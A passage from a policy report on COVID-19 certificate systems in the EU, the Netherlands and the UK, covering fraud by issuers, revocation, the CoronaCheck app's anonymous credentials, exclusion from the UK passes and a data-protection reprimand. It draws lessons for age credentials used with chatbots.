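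North Macedonia, which had joined the EU system, may have been another source. Educated Guesswork noted that most of the suspicious certificates carried signatures from there. The newspaper The Connexion reported that experts suspected unprotected web portals that let outsiders create certificates, and that the authorities switched the Macedonian portal off. If they were right, a real issuer had again signed false statements without its key being stolen. Because scanners accept every issuer on the shared list of keys equally, one unprotected portal in any connected country is enough to produce a certificate that works in all of them. The Commission did require countries to assess their own security before they joined.

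A similar problem had occurred in Germany in July 2021, when two security researchers used a made-up pharmacy to gain access to the portal through which German pharmacies issued certificates. The certificates they obtained were valid. No key had leaked, but the check on who could become an issuer had failed.

In other cases, real health workers sold false entries. The French broadcaster Franceinfo found a seller, also reported on by The Connexion, who claimed to work with a health professional. The professional supposedly used a professional ID card to log in to France's vaccination database and generate genuine certificates. Cases from Ukraine, which had also joined the EU system, are better documented because the country's security service, the SSU, published its findings. In one Kyiv network, which involved the directors of several medical institutions and six family doctors, the doctors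 entered customers' data into the national health system, which passed it to the government's app. In the Cherkasy region, according to another SSU report, doctors at one health centre made up to 100 false entries a month for over a year. They earned almost 2.5 million hryvnias, which would mean about 1,250 sales at the reported price of 2,000 hryvnias (about $70).

SSU's *Volyn region* describes the case closest to a stolen certificate-signing key. A software engineer at a health facility used a doctor's digital signature to enter about 50 false vaccination records. With that signature, the engineer could only access the health system as the doctor, not sign certificates on behalf of the state.

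An outsider can also misuse a key without seeing it. Before Switzerland launched its certificate, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) invited the public to look for faults. NCSC's *Swiss Covid Certificate* (2021) lists a test function, reachable from outside, that signed any input with a private key and returned the result. If such a function had access to the real signing key, anyone who found the function could produce valid certificates.

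### How many were false?

No reliable count of fraudulent certificates exists. In March 2022 the Commission reported a "small number" and traced most of them to individual staff of authorised issuers. According to GTP Headlines' *New EU Mechanism Detects Fake Covid Certificates* (2022), the Commission described the number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates as very low, out of more than 1.7 billion. But it could count only those that somebody had discovered. If a doctor records a vaccination that never happened, the certificate looks exactly like a legitimate one, and neither the buyer nor the doctor has any reason to report it.

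The Ukrainian investigations suggest that the hidden number could be considerably larger. One health centre apparently sold more than a thousand entries before it was stopped. SSU's *Kyiv, Lviv and Rivne* mentions a database of 6,000 customers, but those suspects were forging documents, not all of which would have passed a scanner. Ukrainian rates should not be applied to the whole EU, where controls and attitudes to vaccination differed from country to country. Even 1 million false certificates would have been less than 0.1 percent of the total.

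The engineer in Volyn charged about $75 for a certificate with an entry in the health system and $56 for a paper form without one, so one that would pass a digital check cost only about a third more. A group in Lviv asked 250 euros for an international certificate, close to the 300 euros on the hacker forum. Advertisements are a poor measure of how many certificates people bought. Threatpost mentions sellers in Germany who took about 100 euros from each customer and delivered nothing.

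This kind of fraud is probably a smaller problem for age checks. Thousands of clinics and pharmacies needed to report new vaccinations and tests within hours, and someone at any of them could enter a false record. A date of birth is usually already in a government register, so fewer people need permission to enter one. A teenager who wants an unrestricted chatbot is also unlikely to pay 250 euros when they can borrow an older friend's phone for free. The risk grows if many banks, telephone companies and private firms can issue proof of age, because a verifier that accepts all of them will also accept false proofs from the most careless issuer.

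### Cancelling a certificate

A signature check detects a certificate forged without the key but not a false one signed by a real issuer, so the issuer needs a way to cancel certificates. The EU regulation allowed countries to exchange revocation lists, which contain the identifiers of cancelled certificates. A country could cancel certificates that were fraudulent, issued by mistake or linked to a defective batch of vaccine. The holder was supposed to receive prompt notice and the reason.

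When the Hitler certificate appeared, the EU had no common mechanism for revoking certificates. Some countries could revoke their own certificates at home, but scanners abroad didn't receive their revocation lists. Member states agreed on 27 October to block two of the false certificates in their apps, but the Hitler certificate still passed Threatpost's scan the next day. The Commission adopted an EU-wide mechanism in March 2022, nine months after the EU certificate launched. Countries could then send their lists to the gateway, and other countries could pass them on to their scanning apps. Countries taking part in the exchange had to follow binding rules, but each could choose how to get the lists to its apps. The company Radically Open Security (2022) reviewed the system's public code, and the scope of its review also included two draft designs for revocation.

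Educated Guesswork points out that checking each certificate with a server during the scan would undo the main privacy benefit of offline checks, because the server could track the holder from a restaurant to a museum.

The alternative is to send the whole list to every scanner in advance. This is easy when few certificates have been cancelled, since 10,000 entries at 16 bytes each take up 160 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. After the theft of a key, listing the false certificates would not work, because the thief can always make more. The country would have to list the valid ones instead, which would take 640 megabytes for 40 million people, roughly the population of Poland.

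Educated Guesswork describes a compromise that web browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites. The scanner runs the certificate through a hash function and sends only the first few digits of the result to the server. The server returns every entry that begins with those digits, and the scanner checks them for a full match. Sending 10 binary digits divides 40 million certificates into 1,024 groups of about 39,000. The request reveals only that somebody in a given group showed a certificate, and each reply is about 600 kilobytes. But a busy restaurant would soon download most of the list anyway. Some cryptographic methods hide the request from the server completely but require more computation.

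All of these methods need a fixed identifier in the certificate so that the scanner can recognise one that has been cancelled. This took away almost no privacy with the COVID certificate, because the scanner could already see the holder's name. In an age credential that shows only "over 18", a fixed identifier would again make it possible to link the holder's visits, which ShadowPath is meant to prevent. An issuer can avoid most of this difficulty by issuing short-lived credentials and refusing to renew any that should be cancelled. Except when someone has lost a phone or obtained the credential by fraud, there is less reason to cancel proof of age than proof of vaccination, because the holder will always be over 18.

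### The end of the law and the WHO network

The EU regulation was originally set to apply for 12 months from 1 July 2021. In February 2022 the Commission asked for another year, because countries might need the certificates again and it would be "extremely difficult – if not impossible" to rebuild the system at short notice. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to the extension on 29 June 2022, one day before the regulation would have expired.

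Hardly anyone needed the one-year extension. Member states had lifted all restrictions on travel between them by August 2022, so the law remained in force for about ten months though no EU travel rule required a certificate. The argument for the extension was reasonable given what people knew about new variants, but a government can make the same argument for almost any emergency system, since keeping one running is easier than rebuilding it.

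In December 2022 the Commission reported that the regulation had achieved its purpose, and it didn't propose a further extension. The regulation lapsed on its second expiry date, 30 June 2023, which ended the duty of member states to issue the certificates and accept them from each other.

The technology continued, however, because the World Health Organization decided to take over the EU system as the basis for a global one, now called the Global Digital Health Certification Network. The WHO's specification uses the same signed container for health data, and a draft of its *Logical Model* (2024) includes all the EU certificate's data fields. The purpose is now broader than the EU law's, which covered one disease. The Commission expects the WHO system to help with "on-going and future health threats, including pandemics".

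The EU ended the legal scheme as promised, but it had not committed to retiring the technology. A system that governments justified with one emergency is now available for others. Privacy advocates could call this function creep, but it is a mild case because the WHO took over only a file format and a method for sharing public keys. The EU had never built a database of Europeans' vaccinations to hand over, and the WHO's format does not oblige any government to demand a certificate. If the gateway had collected a record of every scan, what happened to that record after 2023 would have been a much more serious question.

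New York had planned for other uses of its pass from the beginning. Rajiv Rao, then the state's chief technology officer, said in a Deloitte article that the state had deliberately not called the Excelsior Pass a health pass because "we didn't want to limit its use". The state later spent several months looking for new purposes, but without any expiry date forcing it to stop, it gave up because it preferred to spend the money on other projects.

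An expiry date would be harder to apply to age checks. The EU could let its law lapse because the emergency was over and the travel restrictions had gone, but there will always be minors, so a law on age checks has no natural end. Lawmakers could still make it expire unless they renew it, and before renewing it they could ask for evidence on how many minors got through and what happened to the data. Limiting the data a system creates is a safer protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to switch the system off.

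## The Dutch CoronaCheck app: a national pass with selective disclosure

People in the Netherlands kept their COVID passes in the CoronaCheck app. From July 2021 it held the EU certificate for travel and a separate domestic pass for places such as restaurants, theatres and sports venues. The Dutch health ministry, VWS, built the domestic pass with anonymous credentials. This is the closest any country has come to nationwide use of the kind of credential that could prove to a chatbot that a user is over 18.

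The ministry could have used the EU certificate for both purposes. According to VWS's *DPIA EU Digitaal Corona Certificaat & nationaal Coronatoegangsbewijs* (2021), the privacy assessment for both passes, it decided against this because the EU certificate contained more data than a domestic check needed. Ron Roozendaal of the ministry compares the two in a slide presentation. Roozendaal, in *CoronaCheck and more*, lists eleven items in an EU vaccination certificate. The domestic QR code contained only:

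- the first letters of the holder's first name and surname;
- the day and month of birth, without the year;
- the start and length of the pass's validity;
- whether the pass was on paper or on a phone.

The guard at the door saw a green or red screen and, if it was green, the holder's initials and birthday to compare with an identity card. These details disappeared at the next scan, or after four minutes at most. The screen didn't show whether the holder had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered.

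Dutch residents could not use the EU certificate at a Dutch restaurant, so they got the more private pass without choosing it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), suggested also requiring venues that voluntarily asked for proof to use the same system. New York's chatbot law, by contrast, doesn't require companies to accept an anonymous credential.

Switzerland made its more private pass optional. This "light" certificate left out the health data but kept the holder's full name and date of birth. Holders had little visible reason to switch to it. A guard who scanned an ordinary certificate saw the same name and date of birth, according to the Swiss government's website, admin.ch. The light version mainly protected people against unofficial scanners that read the health data in an ordinary certificate's code.

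### How the phone got the pass

Suppose that Maria now lives in Utrecht and wants a pass.

1. She logs in with DigiD, the Dutch government's online login, which supplies her citizen number in encrypted form.
2. The system looks for her vaccination record. The national public health institute has about 82 percent of these records, and doctors, hospitals and local health services have others.
3. Her app sends the record to the ministry's signing server, which checks it against the rules, removes everything except her initials and birthday, and signs the result.
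4. Her phone stores the signed credentials and uses them to make a new QR code every 90 seconds.

The search in step 2 could have revealed to every hospital in the country that Maria was getting a pass. To prevent this, the system sent out a hash of her citizen number, name and date of birth. VWS estimated conservatively that there were about 2⁵⁸ possible inputs (10 million citizen numbers × 365 birthdays × 300,000 surnames × 300 first names). Specialised hardware can try that many, so the system added a long secret value, different for each healthcare provider, before computing the hash. Only a provider that recognised the hash received Maria's citizen number, in a second, encrypted request. A hospital that already had a file on her could still have worked out who was asking.

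Somebody else might log in as Maria, and the assessment rated this one risk as high even after all precautions. The app's DigiD level was less reliable than the ministry wanted, but few people had a stronger one.

The signing server also needed brief access to Maria's data. The ministry kept no central record of passes. A contractor removed her internet address before the request reached the signing server, although the web servers logged addresses for seven days. At this stage Maria had to trust the ministry to handle her data as promised, because the cryptography protected her only later, when she showed the pass.

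### How one signature becomes many

CoronaCheck used Idemix, a type of anonymous credential that IBM cryptographers developed. The software came from an existing Dutch identity app called IRMA. Educated Guesswork's *A look at the Dutch vaccine passport system* identifies the signature scheme as Camenisch-Lysyanskaya, named after its two inventors.

An Idemix signature consists of three numbers, A, e and v, that fit an equation together with the signed data, m:

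Z = Aᵉ × Sᵛ × Rᵐ

Z, S and R are part of the issuer's public key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large public number. That number's prime factors are the private key, and only someone who knows them can find an A that fits.

Each time Maria shows her pass, her phone first picks a random number r, multiplies A by Sʳ and subtracts e × r from v. This multiplies the first term of the equation by Sᵉʳ and divides the second by the same amount, so the result is still Z and the new numbers are also a valid signature. Of these numbers, the phone shows only the new A. It keeps e and v secret, because e never changes and would identify her. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has numbers that complete the equation.

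If a restaurant and a theatre compare their scans, they find two unrelated values of A. The ministry can't match them either, even though it made the original signature, whereas it could match single-use credentials that it had issued in a batch.

An issuer could still single out one person by signing their credential with a key that it uses for nobody else. VWS raised this risk for the EU certificate, and the same trick would work against Idemix, because the scanner has to know which public key to use. Publishing the list of keys lets outsiders notice an unusual one.

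### Hiding the expiry date

Any other detail that stays the same can also identify the holder. A negative test was valid for only 40 hours, so a pass that showed the exact time of the test would have narrowed the holder down to a small group of people.

The ministry asked two developers, David Venhoek and Sietse Ringers, for a way to prove that a test was recent enough without showing its time. Venhoek explains their solution in *Cryptographically proving timed validity without showing an expiry date*. The phone subtracts the current time from the expiry time and proves that it can write the difference as a sum of squares. If 14 seconds remain, for example, it can use 3² + 2² + 1². A sum of squares is never negative, so the pass cannot have expired, and the proof reveals neither the difference nor the squares. The published method used four squares, which made the proof almost too big for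 a QR code. Venhoek and Ringers needed only three and proved that their version was still secure. When Venhoek wrote, the ministry had not yet decided whether to add it to the app.

The June 2021 design was simpler. Maria's phone received a set of credentials, called strips, that together covered up to 28 days. Each strip was valid for 24 hours whether it came from a vaccination, a test or a recovery, so the validity period didn't reveal which of the three it was based on.

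Educated Guesswork calls the strips clunky. If the government had decided to admit only people with a booster, the existing strips wouldn't have shown who had one, and the ministry would have had to invalidate everybody's. The blog suggests leaving the full record in the credential and letting the phone prove only the fact a venue needs. CoronaCheck instead did most of its selective disclosure on the server, which deleted the other facts before signing. An age credential that followed the blog's suggestion could prove "over 16" to one service and "over 18" to another.

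### How many people share the same details?

The random signature doesn't hide Maria if the details next to it identify her. The table assumes that 17 million people are spread evenly over all letters and dates, with birth years spanning 80 years.

| Details shown | Possible combinations | People who match |
|---|---|---|
| Two initials | 676 | about 25,000 |
| Initials and day of the month | 20,956 | about 810 |
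| Initials, day and month | 247,416 | about 70 |
| Initials and full date of birth | 20 million | about 1 |

Leaving out the year therefore made a very large difference. Far more Dutch names start with J than with X, so initials are not evenly spread. Educated Guesswork roughly allows for this and estimates about 200 people per combination. The number is higher for common initials and much lower for rare ones, so VWS had the app leave out one or more of the four details for rare combinations.

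Even a group of 200 offers limited protection to someone who goes out often. If someone with the same initials and birthday visits a gym every Monday and the café next door half an hour later, the two visitors are almost certainly the same person. The guard also sees the holder's approximate age and sex. A strip's start time also stays the same all day. If start times were spread over 24 hours and rounded to the hour, they would divide a group of 70 into groups of about three.

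An age credential can avoid this problem, because "over 18" is true of millions of people. But this works only if the verifier needs no other detail to check that the credential belongs to the person using it.

### Why the pass showed initials at all

The first version of CoronaCheck showed the guard no personal details, so anyone could have got in with a friend's phone. VWS's *Kamerbrief 23 maart*, a letter to parliament from spring 2021, describes a pilot pass with the fields for those details left empty. For pilot events from 19 April, the ministry added the holder's initials and birthday to prevent fraud, as its data protection officer noted. A photo would have tied the pass to its holder more firmly, but VWS thought it would probably be hard to justify on privacy grounds.

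The QR code changed to guard against copying. A screenshot stopped working after four minutes, and the app displayed a moving animation that a still picture couldn't reproduce. Neither measure stopped holders from handing their phone to someone else.

The table above also shows how easy the pass was to lend. The 70 people who share Maria's details make her harder to identify, but their passes would also match her identity card. If the pass had shown only initials and the day of the month, she could have borrowed one from about 810 people, and with initials alone, from about 25,000. The chance that a randomly chosen friend's pass would match her card is one in 250,000 with all four details and one in 676 with only initials. Any detail the ministry removed to protect holders made lending easier to the same degree.

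That assumes the guard looked at the card. In its May 2021 assessment, VWS rated the likelihood of people sharing phones as medium. It was more worried about the retrieval codes sent with test results, because several people could use one code to make passes, and it considered abuse very likely. It recommended systematic ID checks but listed organisations' failure to check ID as a limitation. Even with checks, it expected some people to slip through at busy venues. These are officials' judgements from the start of the scheme, so they can't show how common borrowed passes or skipped checks were. But if a guard didn't look at the card, any borrowed pass worked, and disclosing the holder's initials and birthday did nothing to prevent it.

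Educated Guesswork objects that a guard who does check the card sees the full name, photo and probably date of birth, so there is little point in hiding them in the QR code. A hidden camera could record every card. The best answer is that a scanner can store thousands of codes automatically, while a guard will hardly remember thousands of cards. This is convincing for a football stadium but less so for a small café with regular customers. The ministry also couldn't guarantee that venues used its own scanner, which stored nothing. It watched the app stores for alternatives that saved the data, but admitted that it could not fully prevent them.

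An online age credential relies on device binding instead of a guard, so it would still work on a borrowed phone. Tying the credential to the holder's body, such as with a face scan, would make lending harder. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari warn in *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) that binding a credential to a device or a body can make its holder identifiable again.

### What paper gave up

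The requirements for CoronaCheck in Roozendaal's slides included access for people without a mobile device, so the ministry also offered the pass on paper. People could print it from a website or ask their doctor or test provider to print it. But Roozendaal notes that changing the code every few minutes is "not possible on paper".

A printed code shows the same signature at every scan, so two venues could match it, and so could the ministry if it had kept a copy. The ministry replied that it did not keep passes or signatures. Paper users had to rely on this promise because they lacked the mathematical protection against tracking by signature that phone users had. The paper pass also showed all four personal details, even for people with rare initials.

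The daily strips didn't work on paper either, because few people would print a new pass every morning. According to Educated Guesswork, a printed pass was valid for four weeks after a vaccination or recovery but only 40 hours after a test, so a scanner could tell which passes came from tests. A photo of a printed pass also worked as well as the original until it expired. People who could not use the app therefore had less privacy and passes that were easier to copy.

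### Passes that nobody could cancel

In September 2021 the Dutch MP Aukje de Vries asked the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, about reports that fraudsters were keeping their valid passes. De Jonge confirmed the problem in his reply, published in De Vries and De Jonge's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021). The local health services deleted vaccination records that they had proved false, but the ministry could not automatically withdraw a domestic pass issued from such a record, because the pass contained too little information for the ministry to find it again. For the same reason, a vaccinated person who caught COVID-19 kept a working pass.

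De Jonge defended this as deliberately giving privacy more weight than the prevention of all abuse. He also reported, without giving figures, that more people had recently been sharing QR codes online. He said the ministry blocked those codes so that they produced a red screen. This is consistent with the first answer, because posting a code online also gives the ministry a copy to block. Most of the codes worth blocking were probably printed, since a code from the app expired within minutes.

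VWS had planned to refuse renewal of false EU certificates on phones, so that they would expire within 28 days. This could also have worked for the domestic strips, which had the same maximum life, but only if the signing server rejected the false vaccination records stored on phones. The app kept the original signed record to request new strips, so deleting the record at the health service would not have been enough to stop a renewal. An age credential that relies on short validity instead of cancellation needs a new check at the source each time it is renewed.

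The ministry published CoronaCheck's code and design for anyone to reuse. In April 2022 Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior minister responsible for digital affairs, told parliament that the government would not develop the app into an EU identity wallet but would apply what it had learned. The exchange, Van Haga and Van Huffelen's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022), also mentions the risk that services will ask a wallet for more data than they need. Venues could not do this with the domestic pass, because the ministry had included only the data they needed.

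## The UK's COVID passes: who could not get one and who received the data

England and Scotland introduced separate COVID passes in 2021, and neither used anonymous credentials like the Dutch one. They are useful for judging age credentials mostly because of what happened before people had a pass to show. An issuer can sign a statement about someone only if it can identify that person and has the right facts on record, and in the UK this went wrong for several groups. The Scottish app also sent pictures of users' faces to a private company. Until days before the launch, the government planned to let that company train its software on the pictures.

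### England: no record, no pass

The UK Government's *COVID-Status Certification Review* (2021) lists three ways to get a pass in England. People could use the NHS App, download the pass from the health service's website, or ask for a letter online or by calling 119. The app was open to residents of England with an NHS number, which identifies a patient in the health service's records.

For vaccinated people, all three routes relied on the same records. Vaccination teams entered each dose in a national register and in the patient's GP (family doctor) record. If the entry was missing, a letter was no easier to get than a pass in the app.

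Suppose Maria moves to Leeds in the summer of 2021, after having both doses in Lisbon. She has a smartphone, a passport and an NHS number, but the register doesn't include her vaccinations. The vaccines minister had told MPs that people like her would only need to talk to their GP. This arrangement was due by the end of July but was late, according to Eastern Eye.

An official route for people vaccinated overseas appeared on 9 December, according to an archived version of the UK Government's *Using your NHS COVID Pass for travel abroad* (2021). Maria had to take her proof to an appointment at one of a limited number of vaccination centres in England. News Sniffer's *Covid vaccine*, an archived news report, says some people were told to travel 100 miles. Before 9 December, even a dose from Northern Ireland, which is part of the UK, had not shown up in the system.

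Passes became mandatory at certain English venues on 15 December (The National, 2021), so Maria had six days to get her appointment. She could also show a recent negative test, but would have needed a new one for almost every night out.

People who had received Sinopharm, Sinovac, Covaxin or Covishield waited longer for a pass, although Covishield is the Indian-made version of the AstraZeneca vaccine that Britain used. The UK Government added these vaccines to the scheme on 18 February 2022, according to the update history of its *NHS COVID Pass* page. By then, venues no longer had to check passes.

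Some people with correct records still couldn't get a pass. The NHS can put a "sensitive" flag on a patient's record to hide their contact details, usually because someone, such as a violent former partner, might use them to find and harm the patient. medConfidential (2021), a campaign group for medical privacy, reported that people with this flag couldn't get a pass through the app or by calling 119. Call handlers told them to have the flag removed if they wanted to travel, which meant giving up the protection it provided.

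It is unclear how many people in England were in any of these situations. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it would release its equality assessment of the passes only ahead of any legislation.

### How long did corrections take?

England set up the Vaccine Data Resolution Service to repair missing or incorrect vaccination records. From August 2021 its staff phoned people whose record showed a second dose but no first one. According to Practice365's *Vaccine Data Resolution Service (VDRS)* (2021), the service was for people who had been vaccinated in England, had an NHS number and were registered with an English GP practice. It could not repair the record of someone vaccinated in Lisbon, for example.

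In February 2022 an MP asked the government to ensure that the service met its 21-day target for resolving cases. The health minister Maggie Throup (2022), in *Coronavirus*, replied that the service would contact people within 21 days, and that contact took three days on average. These figures measure only the time to contact, and Throup added that nobody had formally assessed how long people waited for a correct record. A week later Caulfield (2022), in *Vaccine Data Resolution Service*, told parliament that the number of outstanding cases was "not held centrally". Throup gave the same answer about the average time to resolve a complaint.

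Complaints about records could lead to fixes when someone looked for a pattern in them. Healthwatch Milton Keynes, a local patient watchdog, describes one case in *Where do you turn if your COVID record is wrong?* (2022). It collected examples of wrong and missing records and gave them to the regional and national vaccination teams, which found and fixed the causes. Calls to the watchdog about the problem then fell significantly.

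Scotland's helpline recorded complaints, most of them about vaccination records. *Coronavirus (COVID-19) domestic vaccine certification*, a Scottish Government equality assessment from late 2021, reports that the helpline opened about 42,000 cases between mid-July and around the end of October 2021. If each case came from a different person, that would be a little under 1 percent of the population. But the Scottish Government notes that one person could have several cases, and the figure excludes people who gave up without phoning.

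Dates of birth change less often than vaccination records, so an age credential should cause fewer such errors. The people affected would still need someone to correct the errors. An issuer could easily publish how many adults start an application, how many finish it and how long corrections take.

### Scotland: a passport, a face and a matching record

Scotland offered its certificates as PDFs and on paper before it launched the NHS Scotland Covid Status app on 30 September 2021. From the next day, the law required proof of vaccination at late-night venues with dancing and at large events. To use the app, Maria would have gone through these steps:

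1. She photographs her passport or driving licence and takes a live picture of her face.
2. Software from a company called Jumio compares the two faces. If it can't confirm a match, a person checks them.
3. The app looks for her in the Community Health Index, the Scottish health service's register of patients.
4. If it finds a matching record, it shows a QR code for each dose.

Step 3 broke down almost immediately. The system meant to manage traffic between the app and the register couldn't handle the number of users, according to the Scottish Government's *COVID-19 vaccine certificates application issues* (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request. The government said it had no information on how many people had failed to get a certificate in the first two days.

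Jumio, the supplier, said its software matched over 95 percent of users and worked equally well for all groups, according to an earlier version of the Scottish Government's assessment. Even if the 95 percent figure was right, up to 85,000 of 1.7 million checks would have needed a human reviewer. Organisations the government consulted doubted that the rates were equal, because facial recognition often works worst for women and people from ethnic minorities. The December assessment accepted that both groups might fail the automatic check more often, but it relied on studies of such software in general rather than results from the app.

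Trans people could fail at two steps. Their face might no longer resemble the photo on their ID, and the name on the ID might differ from the one in their medical record.

Many people couldn't start the process because they had no suitable document or phone. The Scottish Government collected several figures:

- About 2 percent of people over 70 in Great Britain had no photo ID, according to research for the UK's Cabinet Office.
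- In an unpublished survey by two LGBT organisations, 73 percent of respondents had a usable passport and 68 percent a usable driving licence.
- In 2019, 20 percent of people over 55 in the UK had no smartphone.
- The Glasgow Disability Alliance reported that 60 percent of its members felt digitally excluded.

These figures show who owned documents and phones or felt excluded, not who tried to get a pass and failed. They also overlap, since someone without a smartphone may have no passport either. The assessment mentions smaller obstacles too. Some disabled people kept old phones that suited their needs but couldn't run the app. The app had no audio prompts for blind users, and it held only one person's profile at a time, which was awkward for families who shared a phone.

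The government said it chose facial recognition because it was the most secure way to protect medical records, and that it had no time to build a second identity check before the launch. It relied on the other routes to help people who couldn't use the app.

| Route in Scotland | What a person needed | Who might not manage it |
|---|---|---|
| App | Suitable smartphone, email address, passport or driving licence | People without one of these, or with different names on their ID and health record |
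| PDF from a website | Internet access and details of their vaccination | People who were offline |
| Paper certificate | Up-to-date address at a GP practice | Homeless people, some Gypsy/Travellers, care leavers, many recent migrants |
| Negative test (from 6 December) | A test, and a phone or email address | People who had neither a phone nor email |

### How well did paper work?

Demand for alternatives to the app clearly went far beyond a few people without smartphones. By 20 November 2021, people had downloaded the app more than 1.7 million times, downloaded over 1.2 million PDFs and requested about 516,000 printed certificates. The last two made up about half of the total. This doesn't mean that half of all holders avoided the app, because PDFs were available four weeks earlier and one person could use several routes.

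Paper passes also helped people with phones. medConfidential argued that the government should always advertise an equally valid paper pass, partly because a phone's battery can run out just when the pass is needed. On 18 August 2022 the whole digital service in England failed for about six hours, and travellers struggled to check in for their flights. LBC's *NHS Covid Pass fixed after glitch leaves travellers without vaccination records* (2022) quotes the app's message that there was "no alternative route" in the app or online. Anyone who already had a letter could still have used it.

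Paper certificates worked less well for some marginalised people. The Scottish health service posted them only to the address held by the person's GP, to stop others from ordering them. This could be a problem for care leavers, who move often, and for Gypsy/Travellers with no fixed address. The assessment cites research suggesting that most recent migrants with legal status don't register with a GP. A young trans person could also be outed if a certificate in their old name arrived at the family home. A report quoted by Futurescot warned that homeless people might find it impossible to keep a paper certificate safe. Paper certificates used the same vaccination records as the app, so they didn't help people whose records were wrong.

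Scotland's most inclusive route was the negative test, which it added in December. People registered their result on a government website and showed the confirmation at the door. Any phone that could receive texts would work, and nobody verified the name. This route helped trans people, people with missing records and foreign students. Organisations consulted for the assessment said about 23,000 international students may have had a vaccine that Scotland didn't recognise. But the route was close to self-declaration, because anyone could report a negative result without taking a test.

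An age check can't use that solution, because New York's law and California's draft rules reject a user's own claim to be an adult. A more promising option is to post a letter with a one-time activation code for a phone credential to the address in an official record. This would help adults who can't enrol because they lack photo ID, but a teenager at the same address could open the letter first.

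### The reprimand over the Scottish app

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Scottish Government and the health agency NHS National Services Scotland on 24 February 2022. According to its letter (ICO, 2022), the regulator had expected to see the app's privacy assessment from the beginning of September 2021 but received it on the evening of 27 September, three days before the launch.

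The document disclosed that the company checking users' identities would be allowed to keep their pictures for five days to train its own facial recognition software. The app didn't appear to need this. On 29 September the ICO advised the government to revoke the permission and postpone the launch until it had dealt with the most serious concerns. The government suspended the planned sharing for training but launched the app the next evening.

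Deleting the pictures after five days would have been a weak safeguard, because Jumio would have kept the software it had trained on them. The training may have had a benefit, since software trained on more varied faces may wrongly reject fewer people, and the equality assessment says that Jumio tries to reduce bias by training on large, representative sets of real data. But Jumio could have paid volunteers for their pictures instead of taking them from people who needed a pass. New York's chatbot law, which bans reusing age-check data, would probably forbid companies from training software on pictures collected for age checks.

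The company still had to receive the pictures to compare them. The Scottish Government said this data was not kept, but users could not verify that.

The app also gave users wrong information about their rights. Until 4 October it asked them to consent to the use of their data, but the government was relying on a different legal basis, public task, which lets an authority process data for its official duties whether or not the person agrees. The government had planned to rely on consent for the face check and changed its mind before the launch, but it left the consent statement in the app. The ICO found this misleading and unfair because it made users think they had more control than they did. It affected between 554,504 and 615,639 people in about four days.

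ICO staff also couldn't find the privacy notice in the app or by searching the internet, and had to ask for the link. The notice was long and complicated, partly because it also covered the website, the paper certificates and vaccination bookings. Newspapers then reported that the app shared personal data with Amazon and Royal Mail. Officials told the ICO that the articles contained inaccurate quotations, but the ICO thought the information had come directly from the notice. The government revised the notice several times, but it still broke the law when the ICO sent its reprimand.

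The ICO acknowledged that the case met many of its criteria for a fine, but decided against one because it had received no complaints about the app and a fine would have left less money to fix the problems. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people could hardly object to a plan they hadn't heard of or a notice they couldn't find. The reprimand did not bind the government, though the ICO threatened a binding order if the government didn't rewrite the notice within 30 days. STV News reported that the requirement to show a pass in Scotland would end the following Monday. The notice had therefore been unlawful for almost the whole time people needed a pass at nightclubs.

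The ICO pointed out that people could already get a certificate online or by post, so delaying the app would not have stopped the government from introducing its pass requirement. If the app had been the only way to get a pass, the government would have had a much better excuse for launching it on time.

At first, venues also saw more than they needed. The original QR codes were meant for travel and contained the holder's full name, date of birth and vaccination details, all of which the official scanner displayed. From 20 October the scanner showed only whether the certificate was valid. A day later the app added a domestic page with a QR code and a name that the holder could hide. Hiding the name protected privacy but left the guard with nothing to compare with an ID card, a weakness the first Dutch pass also had.

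### Did the passes achieve their aim?

The UK government was initially reluctant to make passes compulsory. Its July 2021 review concluded that they would benefit public health but place a disproportionate burden on people, particularly those who hadn't yet been offered both doses. The review's call for evidence drew 52,450 responses. Most members of the public who replied were strongly opposed, but opinion polls showed support, so the respondents were probably not typical. The government changed its position in December, when cases of the Omicron variant were doubling every two to three days.

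The Scottish government argued that without passes it might have to close nightclubs and cancel events. Scotland's hospitals were at or near capacity in November 2021, and unvaccinated people were 3.3 times as likely to be in hospital with COVID-19 as those with at least two doses, after adjusting for age. The government also hoped that passes would encourage vaccination and reassure people at high risk. In one poll, 62 percent said a pass scheme would make them more comfortable about going to a venue or event.

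Scotland's First Minister limited the harm to people without a pass by promising never to require proof of vaccination for public services such as hospitals, schools and transport. The Scottish Human Rights Commission (2021) welcomed the promise but was concerned that vaccination certificates had become available before parliament debated them.

The Scottish Government acknowledged that it couldn't separate the passes' effect on transmission from that of other factors. The share of people aged 12 and over with a first dose rose from 86.0 to 90.5 percent after it announced the scheme, but it didn't attribute the rise to passes. The six-country study in *The Lancet Public Health* that the European Commission also cited found that vaccination increased most where few people had been vaccinated beforehand. When the rules covered only places such as nightclubs and events, vaccination increased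 mainly among people under 30. Scotland could therefore expect some effect on young adults, but it had less room for improvement than most places.

In *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, reviewed the evidence on contact-tracing apps and vaccine passes in 34 countries. It found that governments had introduced these tools without agreeing how to measure their success. Passes had a mixed effect on vaccination. In Russia, for example, one in four people continued to refuse vaccination despite plans for mandatory passes. The review found no clear evidence that vaccinated people were less likely to transmit the virus. The Scottish Government, however, argued that they were less likely to catch it in the first place. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because protection faded over several months and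 new variants appeared.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found protests against passes or the restrictions they enabled in more than half of the 34 countries. People who faced structural inequalities were less likely to trust government institutions or use the technologies. Migrants in Scotland, for example, feared that the health service would pass their data to the Home Office, which handles immigration, because the NHS had shared health data with it before. The Scottish Government promised not to share vaccination data this way unless the law required it in exceptional circumstances. Such exceptions can matter, since police in Singapore and Germany used contact-tracing data in investigations.

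A better privacy design could have reassured people who expected the authorities to break their promises, but only if those people believed that the system worked as described. Someone who avoids registering with a doctor for fear of deportation is unlikely to believe that, even if the system uses zero-knowledge proofs.

According to the review, all 34 countries still had the technical and legal infrastructure for passes in 2023. In England, the pass also left the NHS App with many more users. David Paul reported on the technology site DIGIT that the app had 22 million users at the end of 2021, more than 18 million of whom had registered since it began offering the pass in May.

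## Singapore's TraceTogether: police access to data collected for health

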